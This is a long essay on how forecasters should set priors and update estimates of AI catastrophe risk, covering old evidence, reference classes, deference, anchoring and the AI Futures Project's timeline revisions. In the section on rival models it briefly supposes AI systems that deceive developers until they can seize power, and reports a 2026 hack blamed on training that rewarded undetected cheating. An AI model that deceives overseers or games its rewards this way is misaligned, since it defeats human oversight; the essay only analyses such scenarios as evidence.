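The obvious remedy is to use the credence a person had before learning the evidence. Glymour accepts that this works for a coin, where someone who has flipped two heads and a tail can ask how probable that result was before the flips. But Mercury's shift became certain over decades, so a physicist in 1915 would have had trouble choosing the moment "before" the evidence. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the shift in the mid-nineteenth century, and Simon Newcomb got a substantially higher figure around 1890. Both had used an approximation that might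 have produced the whole effect by mistake. Eric Doolittle removed that doubt in 1912 by reaching almost the same value as Newcomb with a different method.

The analyst's new evidence is like the coin, because in January 2025 she could already say how probable the incidents were in each kind of future. The ratio of 3 comes from those judgements. Her older evidence is more like Mercury's orbit. If several years of anecdotes and papers convinced her that AI systems can deceive people, there may be no date on which she could have said how surprising that would be.

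People can also know a fact for some time before they see what it implies. The philosopher Daniel Garber traced Glymour's problem to the assumption that a rational person sees every logical consequence of her beliefs at once. Einstein already knew about Mercury's orbit in 1915, but he had only just discovered that his theory explained it. Similarly, the analyst may have known a fact in 2024 but only worked out in 2026 what it implied for AI risk. If her 10% didn't reflect that implication, she should count it now, even though the fact is older than the cut-off.

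Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. Jefferys says in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour made an elementary error. Howson argues that approaches like Garber's can't succeed and that ordinary Bayesian theory already contains a solution. Eva and Hartmann find drawbacks in all the earlier solutions and offer a new one in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*. On their account, a hypothesis gains support when people become more confident that nothing else could explain the known facts.

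### Going back to before the evidence

Demski's *Problem of Old Evidence* describes the typical Bayesian response as pretending that all the hypotheses were available from the start. Ur-priors, the credences a person sets before any evidence, turn this idea into a rule. Her credence at any time should equal her ur-prior conditional on all the evidence she has at that time.

Meacham shows how the rule can handle old evidence. To test whether the incidents are evidence for catastrophe, the analyst chooses some background evidence, such as everything she knew by January 2025. She calculates the probability of catastrophe under her ur-prior given the background alone, then given the background plus the incidents. If the second probability is higher, the incidents are evidence for catastrophe. Her current certainty that the incidents happened doesn't affect the comparison.

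This approach also stops the order of discovery from affecting what counts as support. Suppose the claim is that at least one of two AI companies has had a security breach. The analyst learns of a breach at the first company, which makes her certain of the claim, and then learns of one at the second. If she measures support by the change in her latest credence, the second breach provides none, although it would have provided plenty if she had heard about it first. If she chooses a background that includes neither breach, each supports the claim.

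The ur-prior is hard to find. It could be the credence she would have had without the evidence, but Glymour doubts that people have such credences for some earlier period, and it isn't clear which period to choose. He imagines that astronomers had measured the bending of sunlight by gravity around 1900. A later physicist who wanted to use this as evidence for Einstein would have to disregard the measurement, but might then have to adopt nineteenth-century theoretical prejudices, which already made the bending seem quite probable.

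Meacham agrees that the question of what someone would have believed can have several answers. The analyst might not know about the incidents because she spent two years on a remote island, or because AI progress had stalled and none took place. Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe could be very different in the two cases.

The answer can also be misleading. Meacham borrows an example from Patrick Maher about an author who knows that her books are popular and takes this as a sign that they are important. If she didn't know they were popular, she wouldn't think popularity had anything to do with importance. So if we judge the evidence by what she would have believed without it, her books' popularity is no evidence of their importance, even though she now believes it is.

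Meacham's preferred version treats ur-priors as a person's present standards for judging evidence, corrected where they break other rules of rationality, so she wouldn't have to reconstruct her past beliefs. These standards could include what she finds plausible apart from any evidence, but after years of reading about AI, she may find that just as hard to work out. The 2% is only a rough substitute, since it already includes evidence about other technologies.

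The stated position is easier to use here. If she starts from 10%, she only has to imagine not knowing what she has learned since January 2025, whereas if she starts from 2%, she has to imagine not knowing anything she has ever learned about AI.

### Borrowed opinions

People can also double-count evidence by treating one another's opinions as independent. *Should we be using Likelihood Ratios in everyday conversation* has a made-up example about whether minimum wages help low-skilled workers. It gives theoretical arguments against them a likelihood ratio of 1/3, an empirical paper in their favour 1.2 and a survey of economists 5. The product is 2. But the economists presumably knew the theoretical arguments, and some may have read the paper. Anyone who has already counted both should ask how surprising the survey is given them. The post suggests that people may need to report only the uncorrelated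 part of each new piece of evidence.

Two forecasters can make this error by updating on each other's estimates. Suppose Anna and Ben both put the risk of catastrophe at 10%. Ben reads a confidential test report with a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to 25%. Anna can't see the report, but she trusts Ben's judgement and also moves to 25%. Neither has made a mistake yet.

Ben then notices that Anna has become more worried. He assumes that she has evidence of her own, multiplies his odds by 3 again and moves to 50%. Anna sees this and follows him to 50%. Ben takes this as further confirmation and moves to 75%. Their only evidence is one report that justifies multiplying the odds by 3, but Ben has now multiplied his by 27.

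Anna was going to follow Ben whether or not catastrophe was coming, so he should have given her first move a likelihood ratio of 1. Her move would have been stronger evidence if she had read the report herself and could have found a flaw in it, though still weaker than a second, independent report.

Clarke suspected that people were treating each other's AI timelines as independent impressions, when everything they knew might come from the same ten or so people. They would then hold their forecasts too firmly. Someone who hears 2035 from eight acquaintances may feel that little could change her mind, even if all eight got the date from one report.

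Clarke later asked readers of two online forums whom they deferred to most on the subject. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports that the 91 respondents most often named themselves or Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her detailed forecasts of transformative AI. Clarke suspected that some of the other people named were deferring to others, so the answers may understate how much people deferred. Some respondents may also have overestimated their independence. One commenter on the results felt "very largely affected" by the dates given by Cotra and another forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, even when apparently forming a separate view. The survey was open to anyone and dates from October 2022, so it is weak evidence about how forecasters in general behave today.

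Published forecasts can overlap in the same way. An analyst who updates on the AI Futures Project's dates for AGI and then on Scott Alexander's, which are largely based on them, counts much of the same research twice. Formulas for combining experts' forecasts can adjust for this overlap, but someone has to estimate its size.

The analyst can also end up counting her own forecast as evidence. After she publishes her 10% estimate, some readers adopt it and repeat it in surveys and articles. Two years later, she finds that many informed people put the risk at around 10%. Some of them got that figure from her, so she would be wrong to treat all of their agreement as independent support for her stated position.

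## Where an independent prior could come from

To avoid that circularity, the analyst needs a prior that doesn't depend on her own forecast. Base rates, rules and conventions can each provide one, but they all require choices, and she makes those choices already knowing that she published 10%.

### Reference classes

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the current one. An insurer pricing a driver's policy, for example, looks at accidents among similar drivers. Sceptics of AI catastrophe often use failed prophecies as their reference class. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that people have expected so many technological apocalypses, and spread the ideas in such similar ways, that there must be a common pattern. It adds that each prediction's reasoning still deserves its own assessment.

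None of those apocalypses happened, so the plain frequency is zero. That can't serve as a prior, because a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gets round this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

chance next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

If the analyst counts 48 technologies that people wrongly expected to end civilisation, the rule gives 1 in 50, or 2%.

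She might object that AI doesn't belong on that list because many of the warnings come from the people who build it. When some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth, physicists reassured them. Suppose she counts only cases in which leading researchers warned that their own technology could kill everyone, and finds three, none of which ended in catastrophe. The rule now gives a prior of 1 in 5, or 20%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise that to 43%, compared with 5.8% if she started from the longer list.

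The figure is as high as 20% because three cases contain so little information that Laplace's two imaginary ones largely determine the result. It doesn't mean that such experts tend to be right, since none on her list were. She could also widen the class to expert warnings of any catastrophe, which would include some more accurate ones. In 2019, shortly before COVID, a report by a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think warnings of human extinction from AI are sincere but wrong, mention this report in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*

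*Memetic Judo #1* points out that the long list of failures suffers from survivorship bias, because some predictions can come true only once and nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. This bias matters less for smaller disasters. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noted in a 2020 forum discussion that no man-made risk has ever killed 10% of humanity, and that the Second World War killed about 2%. The absence of a 10% catastrophe from the record is evidence because people would have survived to write about it.

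People who agree on the reference class can still draw opposite conclusions from it. *How good is humanity at coordination?* (Buck, 2020), which Shah was replying to, describes two views of nuclear history. Optimists see that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and tend to put the existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%. Pessimists see a series of near misses, and tend to put the risk at 40% to 80%.

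Buck, a pessimist, admits that in 1945 he might have given only a 30% chance to the good outcome. If an optimist had given it 90%, the outcome would favour the optimist by a factor of 3. But Buck thinks the optimists would have given about a 5% chance to each of various reckless acts, such as building a doomsday machine, while he would have given each 30%. Every such act that happened favours him by a factor of 6. A commenter objected that he was forgetting the arms treaties and the countries that gave up their weapons.

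One response is to combine several reference classes. In *AI Reference Classes* (2023), Freitas Groff includes the share of species that die out when a more capable species appears, drawing on the large animals that vanished soon after humans arrived. He combines his classes with a weighted geometric mean, which for two equally weighted classes is the square root of the product of their probabilities. He sets some of the weights by intuition.

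Suppose the analyst takes a weighted geometric mean of 2%, from the failed prophecies, and 50%, from a class of displaced species. Equal weights give exactly 10%. Giving the prophecies three-quarters of the weight gives 4.5%, and giving them one-quarter gives 22%. She could easily find equal weights the most natural choice and arrive at her published 10% without having used it in the calculation.

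### Davidson's rule for AGI dates

A rule can remove some of this freedom. The best-known example for AI comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson's report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field at a Dartmouth College workshop. Each year, this person hears how much labour and computing power the field has used, and that it hasn't yet built AGI. Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

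Laplace's rule treats each year as a trial. After 64 failures it gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but it also implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability, and within ten years with 91%. Davidson's solution was to choose the first year's probability separately. If that first-trial probability is f and n years have failed, then:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/f + n)

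With f = 1/300 and 65 failed years, the chance of AGI next year is 1 in 365. The chance of another failure is 364/365 next year, 365/366 the year after, and so on up to 379/380 in the sixteenth year. Multiplying these fractions cancels all but 364/380, which is a 95.8% chance of no AGI within 16 years, so the chance of AGI in that period is about 4%.

| First-trial probability | Chance next year, after 65 failures | Chance within 16 years |
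|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 9% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 0.09% | 1.5% |

The first-trial probability matters most, but the rule doesn't supply it. Davidson got his preferred range, 1/1000 to 1/100, from reference classes, including ambitious technologies that scientists were explicitly trying to build and inventions that transformed work. The failures matter much less. If the first-trial probability is 1/300, 65 years without AGI lower the annual chance only to 1/365. Davidson concluded that anyone who gave AGI less than about a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have believed, before AI research began, that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

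He also tried defining trials by growth in research labour or computing power instead of by calendar years. Both were growing fast, so this put more trials into the years up to 2036 and raised the estimate. His final blend used weights he set by intuition, including 10% for AGI being impossible. It gave an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Progress since 2021 has made that 8% out of date. If an analyst updates the calendar-year version with f = 1/300 to the end of 2025, she has 70 failures and 11 years left, so the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.9%. Yet over the same period, AI systems became able to answer quantum physics problems. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander cites such abilities in support of his 50% chance of AGI by 2034, though his definition of AGI is somewhat less demanding.

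The calculation ignores how close each year's systems came to succeeding. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) lists this among the weaknesses that Davidson recognised. At the time, the omission seemed to make the near-term probabilities too high, because AI was still so far from AGI. By 2026, the omitted evidence mostly supports higher near-term probabilities.

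The rule can still provide a starting point for someone who then updates on everything that has been learned about AI itself. To get from 8% to even odds, she would need evidence that multiplies the odds by about 11.5. To get a prior for catastrophe, she would also need the probability that AGI ends in catastrophe, which the rule doesn't provide. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2100 was 20%, so her prior would be 2% if she puts that probability at 10%, and 10% if she puts it at 50%.

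### Even odds and agreed numbers

The simplest way to express ignorance is to give every possible outcome the same probability, but the resulting prior depends on how the analyst divides up the outcomes. Catastrophe gets 50% if she lists only catastrophe and no catastrophe, but 33% if she lists catastrophe, stagnation and prosperity, although she knows no more in the second case. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research because it also treats the possibilities evenly.

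Opponents can also agree on a prior so that they can compare how strong they think the evidence is. Shah's comment under Buck's post shows how this might work. He considered the claim that an accident with some particular powerful technology will directly cause human extinction. Since the claim names one technology out of many, and people generally try not to go extinct, he suggested starting at about 0.1%. He then worked out how far the arguments about AI would have to move someone:

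| Final estimate | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|
| 10% (Shah's own) | 100 |
| 50% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 9,000 |

In this form, Shah and the pessimists agree that the arguments are strong but disagree about whether they justify an update by a factor of 100 or 9,000. When people offered him single examples of things going wrong, he felt tempted to ask "where do you think the 10% comes from?" because his estimate already assumed that a good deal would go wrong.

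If the two sides can't agree on 0.1%, they could take the geometric mean of their odds. Someone at 2% has odds of 1 to 49, and someone at 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so the mean is 1 to 7, or 12.5%. This compromise is only as well founded as the two opinions it combines.

### The case that no method works

Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such numbers as a basis for public policy. They first made the argument in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and reissued it in October 2026. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or subjective judgement, but that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

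Induction needs a reference class, and the candidates include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these helps us estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. They grant that no event has a perfect reference class, but think human extinction from AI is much further from precedent than even the collapse of the Soviet Union was.

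Deduction needs a reliable model, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that one exists for asteroid risk. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, while physics gives the size that would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent model for AI, where the uncertainty is about technology and government.

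The remaining option is the judgement of people with good forecasting records, but a good record on ordinary questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first always reports it, while the second never goes below 1%, even for events with a one in a million chance. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

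They also suspect that so little evidence bears on the question that forecasts mostly reflect the priors people had when they joined the field. If that's right, the analyst's 10% may be little more than an old independent prior that she no longer remembers choosing.

Aryeh Englander, commenting on the original essay at AI Snake Oil, replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is hard to know if nobody can estimate that risk. They had also recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and Englander asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

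Another reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities as a way to hold forecasters accountable for their predictions about AI progress. But Narayanan and Kapoor already accept forecasts of technical milestones, because those can be checked. They doubt that skill at predicting milestones carries over to predicting extinction.

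*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project that tries to narrow that gap. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the death of a tenth of humanity. People will be able to observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones. This resembles the asteroid method, but without the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. A thousand deaths from faulty medical software might provide very little evidence about the chance that humans lose control of AI.

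The critique applies to both of the analyst's numbers. Her 2% comes from a reference class that Narayanan and Kapoor think is irrelevant, and her 10% comes from a judgement they think nobody can check. The critique gives her a reason to distrust any precise posterior, but no reason to prefer either number as a starting point. She can still use a rough number to decide what to work on, because the critique concerns policy, and Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasts may help private decision makers.

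### When rival models fit the same record

In 2026 a contributor to an online forum made a more mathematical objection, which would apply even to a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. He called a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific models converge on roughly the same value as data come in. The risk of a large asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it, but he argued that the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe is not.

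A model in which AI systems deceive their developers until they can seize power may predict the same events, up to the day of the catastrophe, as a model in which companies and governments keep AI systems under control. If so, each year without disaster has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the posterior odds stay about equal to the prior odds however many years pass. Someone who finds deception the more natural assumption therefore starts with a high estimate of the risk and keeps it.

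New evidence might even push the two sides further apart. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* notes that some people treat incidents like the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face as signs of an independent intelligence that threatens humanity. It argues instead that the hack happened because training had rewarded undetected cheating, and OpenAI then gave its agents impossible tasks and a poorly secured test environment with the usual safeguards off. Someone who accepts the first explanation would see the hack as evidence that catastrophe is more likely, while someone who accepts the second would mainly conclude that companies need better training and security.

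A commenter answered with a story about aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever hit. When they see one the size of a moon approaching, they can still use physics to work out what will happen. The commenter thought that people could likewise learn a great deal about AI risk from what they know about algorithms, economics and politics. The forum contributor replied that the aliens agree on how meteors behave, whereas people disagree about how AI would cause harm.

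His argument depends on the models fitting the record equally well, and it is easier to make a model fit events afterwards than to predict them. Someone who gave a hack like this one a 5% chance predicted it less well than someone who gave it 30%, even if the first person later found an explanation for it. The analyst's likelihood ratio of 3 comes from such predictions, so if she trusts them, the evidence isn't neutral.

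The contributor's remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on which way it should shift their views. His example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of computing resources illegally and without human help.

He also argued that some definitions of catastrophe make the probability impossible to compute. If the event is a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", no finite stretch of history can confirm it, because humanity could still recover later. Two people who try to make the phrase precise may estimate the chances of different events. The analyst's question about extinction or mass death by 2100 has a deadline, so it avoids this problem.

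### One rational credence or several?

Philosophers have a more general version of this dispute. Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational credence in a claim, while permissivism is the view that it can allow more than one.

The analyst's 2% and 10% rest on different evidence, so they don't settle the question. In a better case, she and a colleague have read all the same papers and finish at 25% and 6%. If uniqueness is true, at least one of them has made a mistake, and she should take the disagreement as a sign that the mistake might be hers. If permissivism is true, both could be reasonable. They might differ, for example, in how readily they give up a simple hypothesis for a complicated one.

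Defenders of uniqueness say that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence allows both 6% and 25%, they argue, the analyst has no better reason to hold one than the other. Permissivists can reply that the evidence and her standards for weighing it may together fix a single answer, even though another person's standards would give a different one.

Whether uniqueness or permissivism is right affects what she should do with her stated position. Under uniqueness, her published 10% is worth keeping only if it was the right response to the evidence she had in January 2025. If a rule gives a better answer, she should switch. Under permissivism, the 10% may also express her own reasonable way of weighing evidence, and she would have no reason to give that up for a starting point someone else prefers. But if she got 10% by misapplying her own standards, permissivism doesn't justify keeping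 it.

Real disagreements rarely show which view is right. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was still 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The two groups may have had different but reasonable standards, or one group may have been wrong.

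### Setting a prior after seeing the evidence

The analyst can't forget what she knows, whichever source she uses for her prior. After working out the update from 0.1% to 10%, Shah acknowledged that he hadn't started with a prior, chosen a likelihood and computed the result. He wanted to show how much the two sides agreed on. The factor of 100 is the update needed to get from a plausible starting point to the estimate he already held. If he had started at 1%, the factor would have been 11. Choosing a prior this way can make an opinion easier to discuss, but it doesn't test whether the opinion is right.

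The blogger Dynomight argues in *Good if make prior after data instead of before* that people often have to look at the evidence before setting a prior. In his example, he starts with a 50% probability that aliens are visiting Earth. The evidence consists of strange reports and grainy videos but never a clear picture. That combination seems equally unlikely whether or not aliens are here, so he stays at 50%, which strikes him as absurd.

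He then divides the same 50% more finely:

| Possibility | Prior | Fits the evidence? | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens, and people don't imagine things | 41% | No | 0% |
| No aliens, and people do imagine things | 9% | Yes | 90% |
| Aliens who leave obvious traces | 49% | No | 0% |
| Aliens who allow only grainy videos | 1% | Yes | 10% |

The probability of aliens still starts at 50% but ends at 10%. The first calculation was wrong because it left out how strange the aliens would have to be. Dynomight says he would never have thought of these categories before seeing the reports. He advises using the evidence to find the categories that matter, then asking how probable each would have seemed without it.

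One critic replied that this changes the model more than it changes the prior, and risks counting the data twice. If the analyst builds her categories to suit the data, she gives the data extra influence, and she will be doubly wrong when the data mislead her. The method also looks good in examples where everyone already knows the answer should be low.

In the running example, the analyst had expected serious incidents in 18 of her 90 safe futures. After seeing incidents, she decides she overlooked an ordinary possibility, that companies test AI carelessly and the systems misbehave but never become dangerous. She now says incidents would have occurred in 36 of the 90. They still occur in 6 of the 10 catastrophe futures, so her posterior falls from 25% to 6 in 42, or 14%. She may be correcting a real oversight, or she may be explaining away bad news. Her prior is 10% either way, so an independent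 prior wouldn't have prevented the revision.

The critic suggested splitting the data. The analyst could use the 2025 incidents to decide which possibilities to include, then update only on the 2026 incidents. She would have less evidence to update on, and the split would help only if she hadn't already studied the 2026 incidents when she chose the possibilities.

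## Do forecasters move enough from what they have published?

Whichever starting point an analyst chooses, she has to move away from it by the right amount. If she starts from 10%, she might stop short of the 25% her evidence supports because she is anchored on the old number, because people tend to adjust too little in response to evidence, or because she has told everyone she believes 10%. Psychologists have studied all three tendencies, mostly in people who had no published forecast to defend.

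### What the experiments found

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known anchoring experiment. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% in the group that saw it stop at 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

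A wheel contains no information about the United Nations, so it shouldn't affect an estimate at all. The analyst's 10% sums up years of reading, and she should stay near it unless the new evidence is strong. Her situation is closer to another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product in ascending order. The median guesses were 2,250 and 512, respectively. The right answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little, so the anchor was a figure they had worked out themselves.

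*Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (Edwards, 1968) describes an experiment on how far people revise their beliefs when the strength of the evidence can be calculated exactly. One bag holds 700 red poker chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds of the mostly red bag by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the draw has a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The probability that the bag is the mostly red one is therefore 97%, but a typical participant said 70% to 80%.

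Edwards concluded that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as a single observation should. If the analyst underweighted her evidence as much as his typical participant did, she would move from 10% to between 13% and 15%, instead of to 25%.

The experiment gave his participants a prior of 50%, so they had no opinion of their own to protect. The result suggests that a forecaster could update too little even if she had never published anything. But Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler report in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Much of the daily news about AI is weak evidence, so an analyst who follows it closely could overreact to the headlines and still underreact to a major study.

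Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard tested commitment in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). About a hundred students compared the lengths of lines while hearing other people's answers, many of which were deliberately wrong. Some students wrote nothing before hearing these answers. Others first wrote down their own, either on a pad that they then wiped clean, on paper that they expected to throw away, or on paper that they signed and expected to hand in.

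The students who wrote nothing gave in to the wrong answers most often. Writing on the erasable pad helped students resist a little, and writing on paper helped much more, whether or not they signed it. An analyst may therefore become attached to her 10% even if she writes it only in a private notebook. But the students who stuck to their first answers were usually right, because the pressure came from people who gave false ones. The experiment therefore shows that commitment protects a judgement against social pressure, but not that committed people ignore good evidence.

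The research closest to real forecasting comes from a four-year tournament on geopolitical questions. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) analysed more than 400,000 predictions from the tournament on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters revised often and by small amounts, while less skilled ones tended to reaffirm their first forecast or make rare, large changes.

An analyst could be wrong to read this as advice to take small steps. The forecasters who took small steps did better because their initial forecasts were better, which left them less to correct. If the analyst's 10% should have been 40%, small steps will keep her wrong for longer. The tournament forecasters also had their answers scored once the questions were settled, while she may never find out whether 10% was a good estimate of catastrophe by 2100.

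### A test that doesn't need the answer

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test for forecasts whose outcome nobody knows yet. It compares two quantities:

- movement, which is the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's credence
- uncertainty reduction, which is the fall in p(1 − p), where p is the credence

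Uncertainty in this sense is highest at 50%, where it is 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction. The reason is conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's credence is the average of tomorrow's possible ones. With p for today's credence, q for tomorrow's and E for an expected value, the rule is E[q] = p, and so:

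expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

The two outcomes that the analyst foresaw in January 2025 show how this works:

| What happens | Chance | Movement | Uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents (10% to 25%) | 24% | 0.0225 | −0.0975 |
| No incidents (10% to 5.3%) | 76% | 0.0022 | 0.0401 |
| Average | | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |

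The averages match, but the figures within each row do not. If the incidents occur, she changes her forecast and becomes less certain, even though she has followed Bayes' rule exactly.

Now suppose she publishes four estimates over several years: 10%, 25%, 8% and 30%. The squared changes are 0.0225, 0.0289 and 0.0484, so her total movement is about 0.10. Her uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.21, so her uncertainty reduction is −0.12. She has moved a good deal and ended up less certain than she started, as would someone who overreacts to every headline.

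One stream like this proves little, because the equality holds only on average. A rational forecaster expects the sum of the movement so far and the remaining uncertainty to stay the same, on average. In the analyst's stream, this total started at 0.09 and has reached 0.31. Since the total can't be negative, a rational forecaster who starts at 0.09 has at most a 29% chance (0.09 ÷ 0.31) of ever reaching 0.31. It would take many streams to show that the analyst overreacts, and 20 forecasts about AI wouldn't count as 20 separate streams if the same few events had moved them all.

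The test can also identify forecasters who move too slowly. Someone who goes from 50% to 95% in nine steps of five points has a movement of only 0.02 and an uncertainty reduction of 0.20. If most of her forecasts follow this pattern, she is probably keeping each new estimate too close to the last. Frequent small revisions are a good sign only if some of them reverse direction.

A forecaster who stays at 10% regardless of new evidence passes the test, because her movement and her uncertainty reduction are both zero. On a question that resolves soon, her credence would have to jump to 0% or 100%, and over many questions those jumps would reveal poor forecasting. A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100 can't be checked this way for decades, so the test can't identify a forecaster who has stopped responding to evidence.

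### The AI Futures Project's dates

Few AI forecasters have left a record detailed enough to study. The AI Futures Project is an exception, because it has published revised dates several times since releasing the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, coding agents speed up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. In the forum discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the forecasters explained that these dates were earlier than the group's medians but close to most members' single most likely year.

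The later updates concern different milestones. An automated coder is an AI so good that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher is a later milestone, when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The table gives the medians of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

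| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Before METR's report | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Most of the change came from how the group modelled AI's contribution to AI research, rather than from new evidence. Kokotajlo felt the new dates were too late, but decided his intuitions were probably wrong and mostly went with the model. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quotes him as saying that events were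 going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

Lifland's own dates moved less than the model's. In April 2025, the old model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland distrusted it and said 2030. By December 2025, his median for an automated coder, a slightly less demanding milestone, was mid-2032. Someone who mistook the model's output for his opinion would have overestimated how far he moved.

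By April 2026 the forecast dates were getting earlier again, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives specific reasons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time for AI's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability, from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. The new doubling time responds to a measured trend, but a reader would find it much harder to check the change in the level that trend has to reach.

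The August revision was smaller. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said that their dates had become slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident, partly because three methods of forecasting the automated coder gave similar answers. They also judged that progress was going 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. In a footnote, they acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the model's settings. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before he set some of his. Anchoring could enter a quantitative forecast this way, because an author who knows which date a setting will produce may unconsciously favour settings that give a date close to the one he published in the spring.

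Augenblick and Rabin's test needs the probability of one fixed event, so it can't be applied to medians. Judged by that kind of probability, Lifland's record looks steadier than the table suggests. In December 2025 he gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by the middle of 2027, and in August 2026 his 10% date was June 2027. Between those forecasts his median came forward by about two and a half years, but his probability of a very early arrival hardly changed.

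### What METR found at Anthropic

The large revision came in November, after a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 people. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

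The main measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this share is very uncertain.

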